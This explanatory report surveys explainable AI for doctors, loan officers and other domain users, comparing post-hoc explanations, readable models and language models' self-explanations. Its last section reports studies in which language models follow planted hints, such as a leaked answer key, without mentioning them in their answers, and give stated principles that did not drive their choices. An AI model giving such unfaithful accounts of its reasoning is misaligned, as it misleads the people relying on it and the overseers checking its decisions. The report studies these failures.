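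The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chat tool that uses written notes on each type of explanation. The notes cover its purpose, how the software produces it and what it can't establish. When a user asks a question, the tool identifies what they want to know and checks the notes on the explanation currently on screen. If that explanation can't provide the answer, the tool gives the reason, then shows one that can. The design draws on research that found students give up misconceptions more readily when a teacher both explains the error and supplies the right account.

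In an online test, 316 people saw either SHAP charts or curves. One group got only a short note on what the explanation shows. A second group used a version of the tool that said what the explanation could not show but offered no alternative, and a third used the full tool. Both tool groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without the tool, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

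| Recognised that the explanation could not answer | Note only | Told the limits | Told the limits and shown an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large gains, and every step in the table is statistically significant. With SHAP charts, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.4% even on the four questions that the explanation did answer. It would have fallen there if people who had used a tool had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. The overall accuracy reported for SHAP charts doesn't quite match the figure calculated from its two parts, but the gain is about 27 percentage points either way.

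The test favoured the tool because the researchers had included the misreadings from their interviews in the notes, then tested people on the same kinds of question. A misreading that nobody had anticipated would be harder to catch. They also tested people straight after using the tool, so the results don't show whether the lesson would last a week. They left chat without a statement of limits out of the larger test because it had failed in the interviews, so the case against it rests on nine people. The participants were members of the public, and no one measured whether they made better decisions. Even with the full tool, they missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

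A language model sorted the questions people asked and classified about 77% of them as going beyond the explanation those people had been given. A hospital that gives doctors one SHAP chart per patient may leave most of their questions unanswered, and the doctors may be answering these questions themselves without realising it.

### What moves to software and what stays with staff

Software can do the repetitive part of an intermediary's job. It can run an explanation method on request, convert the results into familiar units, find the chart that fits a question and show every user the same warning about the method's limits. If the lender's loan officers ask 110 questions a day, they no longer have to wait for four intermediaries who can answer only 96.

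But at 94% accuracy, a chat tool would misinterpret about seven of those questions, and its answers to them would look like all the others. Staff would have to sample the conversation records to find the errors. The records would also show which questions the tool can't answer, something interviews with busy users seldom reveal.

Staff must also choose the explanation methods, describe each feature in terms a loan officer would use, write the functions and note what each explanation can't show. This takes knowledge of both machine learning and lending, and because the software repeats these notes, a mistake in them would reach every user. The work is mostly done once for each model, so a small team could serve far more people this way than by explaining predictions one at a time, although it would have to revise the notes whenever the model changed.

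Staff must also investigate when a user finds something odd. A better tool would have given the Dutch intelligence officers stronger evidence for their suspicion that the model misread burglary times, but someone would still have had to look at the code.

Domain users still make the decision, and the loan experiment suggests that easier access to explanations can make people worse at rejecting bad advice. A lender could add the Navigator's warnings to its chat tool and ask officers to record their own judgement first. It should then test officers on some past applications with known errors and count how many errors they catch with and without the tool.

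## Models designed to show their reasoning

With an interpretable-by-design model, a loan officer sees the calculation that produced the score, and if part of it looks wrong, she may be able to correct that part herself. A SHAP chart comes from a method separate from the model, so a chat tool has to warn her about what the chart can't show.

### The case against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and explaining them afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model and could replace it. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in one case in ten, users can trust neither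 the explanation nor the model.

This argument is strongest against a simple model used to approximate a complex one. A local explanation can be accurate about one prediction without reproducing the rest of the model.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to score the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so race can help reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Outsiders can't check whether it does because the company keeps the formula secret.

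COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, 73% of the forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). Rudin describes a model with three rules about age and past crimes that predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does. A judge reading those rules would notice that they ignore the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know that.

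Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. She does see one serious obstacle to readable models, because a company can hardly charge for a model made of three rules that any court could copy.

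### When methods disagree about one prediction

In their viewpoint article *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2024, journal version 2025), Swamy, Frej and Käser also argue for abandoning post-hoc explanation. Unlike Rudin, they expect neural networks to remain dominant and want to make the networks themselves readable. They set five requirements for any explanation that people use in decisions.

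| Requirement | Their complaint about post-hoc methods |
|---|---|
| Real-time | Computing an explanation often takes tens of minutes |
| Accurate, with a stated certainty | Most explanations come with no measure of confidence |
| Actionable | This depends entirely on which inputs the model happens to use |
| Understandable to people outside computer science | Charts of tables and time series rarely are |
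| Consistent | A different random starting point can give a very different explanation |

The first complaint is too broad, since health workers using TalkToModel typically got an answer in just over a minute. The last complaint is better founded, because *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's.

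Swamy and colleagues rely most on studies in which different methods explained the same prediction differently. These studies cover more than 50 methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

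The researchers measured such conflicts by comparing the top features in two explanations. Suppose one method lists income, debt and age, and another lists income, debt and bankruptcy. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. If debt raises the score in one list and lowers it in the other, sign agreement is 0.33.

Agreement between methods varied widely. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions of an image almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while two other methods ranked the pixels with a correlation of 0.001. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements. In 86% of the responses, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no answer. *Evaluating the Explainers*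 (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that five methods differed on what mattered in predicting whether students would pass online courses.

The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, so this evidence does not show that black boxes cause the problem. The conflict was sometimes worse for neural networks, though. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so choosing a method means choosing which requirement to give up. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can also agree without either being faithful to the model.

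Disagreement between explanation methods does more harm when the person explaining has something to gain. A lender in a dispute with an applicant, for example, could run several methods and send her the result that best suits the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that this makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties.

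### The defence of post-hoc explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argues that they can still be useful. Doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't reproduce what happened in their brains, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it describes.

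Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with highlighted images than with the black box alone, and were better at overruling its mistakes. In another experiment they cite, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. These are favourable examples, and the wider evidence is mixed. In most of the clinical trials described earlier, nearly all the improvement came from the model's output rather than its explanation.

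An example in one of their footnotes suggests where the defence holds. A manager says he is turning down a project because there is no budget, but his real worry is his own position. The lack of budget may be a good reason, but finding more money would not change his mind. An unfaithful explanation misleads a refused loan applicant in the same way. But a radiologist benefits from highlighting that draws attention to a real lesion, whether or not it shows how the model works.

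### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Many versions also include terms for selected pairs of features:

$$s(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

Here *β*<sub>0</sub> is a starting score, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the curve for feature *i*, and *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the surface for features *i* and *j* together. The second formula turns the total into a probability. In an explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, small decision trees learn the curves. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists other versions that use neural networks instead.

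The turbine engineer would see one curve for brake temperature and another for vibration. In an invented example, the score might start at −1.4, with this morning's temperature adding 1.9 and the vibration adding 0.9. The total of 1.4 gives a risk of 0.80. If she knows that the temperature sensor is faulty, she can take out the 1.9, and the risk falls to 0.38. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) can call such local explanations exact because they use the same numbers the model adds up. They still don't show that heat wears out brake pads.

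Pairs of features are harder to read. A model with 1,400 features has 979,300 possible pairs, so designers must leave out nearly all of them for anyone to be able to read the rest. Curves can also mislead where there are no data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that their additive model's curves bent steeply in places where it had no training examples. They print a histogram of the training data behind each curve, so the engineer could see which parts to ignore.

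### Correcting a concept bottleneck

Curves are no use for an x-ray, because no single pixel means anything to a doctor. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the task into two steps:

$$\hat{c}=g(x),\qquad \hat{y}=f(\hat{c})$$

The model's first part, *g*, turns the x-ray image *x* into scores for concepts that doctors already use, such as a narrow joint space or a bone spur. The second part, *f*, makes its prediction from those scores alone. The first part remains a black box, but the doctor can compare its scores with the x-ray.

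Suppose a network estimates the probability of severe arthritis in a knee from three concepts, one of which is a bone spur. Its weights, invented for this example, are 2, 1 and 3, and its bias, also invented, is −3. The doctor looks at the x-ray and sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, so she sets that concept to 0.

| | Network's concept score | Contribution | After the doctor's correction |
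|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space (weight 2) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Calcification (weight 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bone spur (weight 3) | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Bias | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Probability of severe arthritis | | 0.75 | 0.27 |

This is a form of oversight because the doctor can notice a specific mistake, correct it and see how the prediction changes. With only the 0.75 and a heat map, she could accept or reject the prediction, but she would have to guess how much the false spur had affected it. The software could also show her what to check first. Setting calcification to 0 would only lower the probability to 0.71, so she needn't spend time checking it. A record of her corrections would show technical staff whether the network kept mistaking the same flaw for a spur.

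The correction helps only if the doctor is right about the spur more often than the network is. It also changes one patient's result and leaves the network as it was.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three different ways and compared each version with an ordinary network.

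| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Both parts together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| First part, then second part on its output | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Separately, with the second part learning from people's labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Using concepts did not worsen the model's predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. When the researchers corrected the model's values for two of the ten knee concepts, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They took the correct values from the dataset's labels, so no doctor made the corrections. They say that proving a benefit for radiologists would need careful human studies.

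Correcting the concepts can also make predictions worse. In one version, where the researchers gave the concepts little weight during training, entering the true values made the predictions slightly less accurate. A hospital should therefore test corrections on past cases before it lets doctors make them.

### Information hidden in the concepts

A concept score can include information unrelated to the concept it is named after. If the network raises the spur score from 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of severe arthritis rises from 0.75 to 0.85. A network whose two parts train together could learn to give the higher score to x-rays from a hospital with sicker patients. The doctor would read both scores as "probably a spur" and not know that the hospital had affected the result.

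*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several studies that found such leakage. It is possible because ten decimals can carry far more information than ten yes-or-no answers, which allow only 1,024 combinations. Training the parts separately prevents this, because the second part learns from people's labels instead of the network's decimals. On the birds, the error rate was 4 percentage points higher with separate training than with joint training, so some of the accuracy of joint training may come from information that the concepts are supposed to exclude.

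A concept may also respond to the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The test relied on post-hoc methods, which are themselves open to doubt, but the result is still a good reason to check what makes a spur score rise.

Even entering a correction can be awkward. In some networks, a concept is an internal number with no fixed value for "yes" or "no", so the software has to estimate which number matches a doctor's answer. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), it uses a number near the top or bottom of the concept's range in training.

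Labelling the concepts also takes specialists' time. Labelling ten concepts on each of 36,369 x-rays would take about 1,010 hours, assuming ten seconds per label. The knee data already had these labels because radiologists use the same concepts to grade arthritis. Other hospitals may have to pay for them, although Koh and colleagues matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the x-rays, which would cut the time to roughly 250 hours. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* also mentions a method that converts an existing network using a small labelled sample.

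### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares a new case with stored examples. In the simplest form,

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\lVert x-z_i\rVert$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is a prototype, the bars measure its distance from the new case, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight. Suppose an x-ray is 0.5 from a typical arthritic knee, with weight −1, and 2.0 from a typical healthy one, with weight +1. The score is 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. The doctor sees the two stored x-rays beside the new one, with the distances.

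Comparing a new case with similar past ones resembles how doctors learn, and nobody has to label concepts. The difficulty is in measuring similarity. For images, a network usually compares its own internal descriptions, and those of two x-rays can be similar because the same machine took them. The doctor would then see two knees that look nothing alike, with no reason given for the match. If the knees did look alike, she would probably assume that the network had matched them on the feature she noticed, which may also be wrong.

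In the trial by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians dated pregnancies from ultrasound. Explanations of this kind did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with seeing the prediction alone.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let the weights vary from case to case. Their networks produce numbers, unlike the self-explanations that language models write in words. The basic form is

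$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly concept *i* is present and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is its weight for this particular input. A bone spur could have a weight of 3 for one patient and 0.5 for another. The doctor would see a short list of concepts with their weights.

This format alone does not guarantee a useful explanation. A network could have a single concept that always equals 1 and put its entire calculation into the weight. The explanation would then attribute every prediction to that one concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore set five conditions. Each contribution must affect the result independently of the others, and increasing one must never lower the result. The concepts must be few and mean something to people, and the weights must change only slightly between similar cases.

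To enforce the last condition, they add a penalty during training:

$$\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_x^h(x)\bigr\rVert$$

The first term inside the bars is how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. The second is how it would respond if the weights stayed fixed. If the two match, the doctor can use the weights to predict the effect of small changes. A larger *λ* makes the explanations more stable but sometimes lowers the model's accuracy. For handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest.

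Self-explaining networks have the advantage of giving stable explanations. When the researchers added faint noise to an image, the prediction hardly changed, but several post-hoc explanations changed visibly. In their tests, the self-explaining networks' explanations were consistently the most stable.

These networks can also learn concepts without labels, but readers then have to work out what each concept means. To help them, the researchers show the training images that activate each concept most. One concept learned from images of digits seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. In another test, a network mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error. A user with no training in machine learning could have understood that mistake.

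### Elton's proposal for confidence and warnings

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) doubts that readable models will ever replace complex networks. He proposes that a network should give a decision and an explanation, with a confidence level for each, and warn the user when a case falls outside its training data. A doctor could then see when a diagnosis is fairly certain but the stated reason for it is not.

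Elton starts with networks that judge whether a lump in the lung is cancerous and also score its visible features, such as its shape and texture. Their designers present these scores as an explanation. But the diagnosis and the scores come from separate branches, so the diagnosis need not depend on the scores at all. Elton would test the connection with

$$R(A_j)=\sum_i \mathrm{MI}(L_i,D)\,\mathrm{MI}(L_i,A_j)$$

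where *L<sub>i</sub>* are the network's internal numbers at the point where the branches divide, *D* is the diagnosis and *A<sub>j</sub>* is one visible feature. MI, or mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A score near zero would expose an explanation unrelated to the diagnosis. A high score proves less, because shape and cancer go together in patients, so the two branches could use the same internal numbers for different reasons. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem because the prediction has to pass through the concepts.

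For the warning, Elton suggests drawing the tightest possible boundary, called a convex hull, around the network's internal descriptions of its training cases. Any case on or outside the boundary triggers an alert. This would probably give far too many false alarms. With 1,000 training cases, a new case from the same population falls within the range seen so far on any one measurement with probability 999/1,001. If there are 512 independent measurements, it falls within all the ranges with probability

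$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{512}\approx 0.36$$

At least 64% of ordinary patients would therefore trigger the alert, and more would in practice, because the hull is smaller than the box formed by the ranges. The alert can also miss real gaps in the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed cases from the middle of their datasets and tested two models on them. Both models did worse on those cases, but a hull around the remaining inputs would not have flagged them. Distance to the nearest training cases would be a better warning.

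### Whether simple explanations can capture deep networks

Elton's doubts about readable models rest on double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new cases fall, rise, then fall again as the network grows. The second fall begins once the network is large enough to fit every training example. He infers that deep networks fill in smoothly between memorised examples rather than extracting general rules, so no simple set of rules can describe how they work.

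The conclusion doesn't quite follow. To handle cases that fall between its examples, a network has to treat some cases as similar, and it might do so using features that people recognise. Koh and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they searched an ordinary network for the knee concepts, which it had never learned explicitly, their estimates correlated with the doctors' labels at 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the concept bottleneck. The ordinary network therefore contained much of what the doctors looked for, though in a less accurate form.

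Elton has stronger evidence from a study of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Networks with the same design, data and accuracy gave different visual explanations when only their random starting values differed. An explanation that a hospital has checked for one network may therefore be wrong after technical staff retrain that network. Even if no simple account describes a whole network, a designer can build a network that has to use the doctor's concepts, as the knee results show.

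### How accurate readable models are

For tables of data, recent comparisons mostly support Rudin. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an additive model that includes every pair of features on 300 datasets. It did well, ranking 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories. But with a table of 20 columns, a reader would have 190 surfaces to inspect, one for each pair.

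The researchers also compared it with LightGBM, a leading black-box model that combines many decision trees, on 22 datasets with gaps cut into them. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. The additive model lost less accuracy on 18 of the 22, and its average advantage was 0.25. Two datasets account for more than half of that average, which falls to about 0.10 without them. A turbine company might still value the difference, because new weather or new equipment will create gaps in its data.

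*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a short formula were among the best at predicting quantities. The lender's task is to sort cases into two categories, and no method was consistently best at that, so the lender would have to try several on its own records. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. The study measured readability by features such as the size of a tree and did not ask people to read the models.

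### When people misread readable models

A model can be hard to understand even when every step is visible. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of decision trees, which become hard to interpret once they grow deep or wide. Krishna and colleagues cite a finding that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

The data scientists Kaur and colleagues tested may be another example, since some worked with an additive model and most of the group still missed the planted fault. The bike-rental experiment also used an additive model, but every participant saw its curves, so the experiment can't show whether the curves helped.

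Researchers could easily design an experiment with concepts. They could give radiologists past x-rays on which the network had scored some concepts wrongly. Half the radiologists could edit the scores, while the others would see only the prediction and a heat map. The important results would be how many wrong predictions each group corrected and how many correct ones it replaced with wrong ones.

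### Larger networks and language models

Swamy and colleagues propose two designs. In InterpretCC, one part of a network selects a few features or groups of features for each case, and the rest of the network receives only those. A doctor gets a short list of what the model used. The researchers say the list is certain to be accurate, but it doesn't show how the network used each item. The part that makes the selection also receives all the features, so its selection can carry information about the ones it leaves out. For example, if it selected a patient's blood pressure only when other test results looked bad, the selection alone would signal those bad results to the rest of the network.

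Their other proposal, I2MD, applies to language models. Developers save copies of a model during training, extract from each copy a map of the facts it has learned, and compare the maps to see when each skill appears. They can then add training data where the model is weak.

I2MD explains a model's development to the people who build it, and its extraction is too slow to use during a consultation. Concept bottlenecks are also hard to adapt for this purpose. Radiologists agreed long ago on ten concepts that can be used to grade a knee, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts a general language model would need to answer questions on any subject.

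## Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its answers without anyone listing its concepts in advance. A doctor who asks one whether a patient is likely to have heart disease can also ask why and get a reply in plain language within seconds. Unlike a narrative explanation, this self-explanation comes from the model that gave the answer, so the doctor doesn't need technical staff to run an explanation method first. However, she still needs a way to tell whether the self-explanation is faithful.

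A domain user might see a language model's reasoning, its justification for an answer, or a trained description. Chat tools can show the first two. Researchers and developers use trained descriptions, mostly to audit models.

| What she sees | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, or "chain of thought" | The model writes it before the answer | It may leave out what decided the answer, or the answer may not depend on it |
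| Justification | The model writes it after the answer | Good reasons for an answer need not be the ones that produced it |
| Trained description | A model trained for the task puts another model's internal numbers, or its own, into words | It may invent details or repeat errors in its training examples |

### Good reasons that did not produce the answer

A language model writes piece by piece, and everything it has already written can influence what comes next. Reasoning written before an answer can therefore affect that answer, but a justification written afterwards can't. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) question models' explanations more generally, arguing that a model writes an explanation by the same process as the answer and has no information about that process to draw on. People have a similar problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)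 cites classic psychology experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the causes.

In the best-known demonstration in language models, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The cues could influence the models' answers without the models acknowledging them in their reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. A doctor who mentions that a senior colleague suspects heart failure may plant such a cue without meaning to.

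Young gave 12 models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. He then searched for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where a model had followed it to a wrong answer.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint in about a third of cases. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Models usually cited the professor openly, but when the hint involved stolen or leaked information, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 63% of cases.

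A word search misses paraphrases, and some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear for other reasons. The reasoning may therefore be less open than the table suggests.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the researchers sampled a small Gemma model's reasoning 16 times, its score for acknowledging a professor's hint rose to nearly 0.9. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference with less obvious hints. The objection is fair as a point about what a model can report, but a doctor normally reads only one explanation. If it leaves out the deciding factor, it will mislead her whether researchers call it incomplete or unfaithful.

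A model can also give nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. It excluded passages about which source the model had relied on, and found that the two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar to each other as those from cases with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly with its answer. When the reasoning for "yes" and "no" is so similar, reading it tells the doctor little about why the model chose one over the other.

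### Measuring how much an explanation reveals

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) defend self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that planted hints are becoming a poor test because newer models are influenced by them less often. Their alternative is a form of simulatability, in which an observer uses the explanation to predict the model's answers in similar cases.

In their test, a language model first reads about one patient, judges whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then reads about a second patient, who differs in at most two details, and predicts what the model will answer. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The second patient comes from the same real dataset, which avoids medically absurd combinations. The researchers score the explanations by their Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

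$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without explanation}}{1-\text{accuracy without explanation}}$$

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the score is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, which means they removed a third of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions less accurate. Dividing by the largest possible gain allows a high score even when there is little room for improvement, but it can make small gains look large, since a rise from 0.94 to 0.96 also scores 0.33.

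The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average score was highest for predicting diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%).

Scores for self-explanation rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Some of the remaining errors come from the models' inconsistency, since nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. For one Qwen model that scored 36%, the researchers estimated that even a perfect observer could have reached only 78%.

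Any sensible explanation might help an observer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with an outside model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
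| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, the models' own explanations did better than an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small, between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points for an observer who starts at 70% accuracy. An outside model's explanation provided at least 88% of the benefit in each family, so most of the gain came from having a reasonable argument for the answer.

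The observers were five language models, so the test shows that the explanations contain useful information but does not show that a doctor would find it.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9% for the leading commercial models. If a lender's language model explained 2,000 decisions a day and 6% of its explanations were misleading, about 120 a day would mislead observers about a similar applicant.

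In one example, a self-driving car must either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. It gave as its reasons the equal numbers and "the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and women. Under the stated principle, the car should still have continued straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

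Nothing in the first explanation looks wrong. It states a common principle that fits the choice. Only the second case shows that the principle did not determine the choice, and that the victims' sex probably did.

Most misleading explanations do not seem to hide a bias of this kind. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled observers more often if the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. They also caution that the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not hold for a model that has one.

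Their early experiments found that explanations tended to be more informative when the model stated higher confidence in its answer. This gives some support to Elton's proposal that a model should report its confidence, although he wanted a separate confidence figure for the explanation.

### How much people gain

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested human observers. Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly but knew little about explanation methods. The students saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly and the second whether some birds do. The students then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

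The students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. By the formula above, their NSG was about 0.05, lower than that of any of the 18 models. The comparison is rough because the questions and models were different, but it gives little reason to expect people to gain as much as language models do.

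The students' comments help to show why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they never mentioned. Sometimes they made predictions worse. One explanation said that other jobs were more dangerous than delivering mail, which led a student to abandon a correct prediction and conclude that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

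Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1, the stronger model, by about 15. Hong and Roth say GPT-4.1 had less to gain because it could already predict many answers without help.

Unlike the students, the judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer. The table shows one typical condition, in which GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations and GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions.

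| Judge | Attempted a guess | Right when guessing | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, without explanation | 62.3% | 76.9% | 47.9% |
| Weaker, with explanation | 94.0% | 75.7% | 71.2% |
| Stronger, without explanation | 74.0% | 73.1% | 54.1% |
| Stronger, with explanation | 85.9% | 75.7% | 65.0% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The weaker judge's guesses became slightly less accurate, so its overall gain of 23 points came entirely from guessing more often. The explanations made the judge more likely to answer, much as they made the students more confident. The students had to guess every time, so guessing more often could not raise their scores.

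The judges were also poor substitutes for the students. On questions both answered, a judge made the same prediction as a student only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is another reason not to assume that people would benefit as much as the language models Mayne and colleagues used.

### Training a model to describe its own workings

If models don't explain themselves faithfully when asked, training might teach them to. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with a particular kind of content. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about this process (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*).

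| Question | Source of the right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | Published labels from an automated method that matches descriptions to the texts in which a feature is active | A feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" responds to city names |
| What would happen if other activations replaced these? | The researchers replaced them and reran the model | With activations from a sentence about Rome, the model might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy" |
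| Would the answer change without this part of the input? | The researchers removed it and reran the model | Without "Hint: A", the model might choose B |

The question about the input is the most useful to a doctor or loan officer because it concerns facts they can see. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of removing a hint exactly right only 9% of the time. After training, it reached 83%, while a Llama model trained the same way to predict Qwen's behaviour reached 58%. Qwen also predicted the effect of replacing its own activations better than Llama did (64% against 54%).

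A Llama model explaining itself scored 76 out of 100 on feature descriptions, compared with 70 for Qwen. Training a model to explain itself also took far less data. Llama reached at least 71% of its final score on every measure with less than 1% of the examples.

Li and colleagues attribute a model's advantage in explaining itself to similarity between activations. A model can already process its own activations, while a different model has to learn how they correspond to its own. A much larger Llama scored 64 when it started without a translation between the two models' activations, and 74 when the researchers trained one first. An older Llama of the same size as its successor scored 77 on the successor's features. Its activations were similar enough for it to explain those features as well as the successor did.

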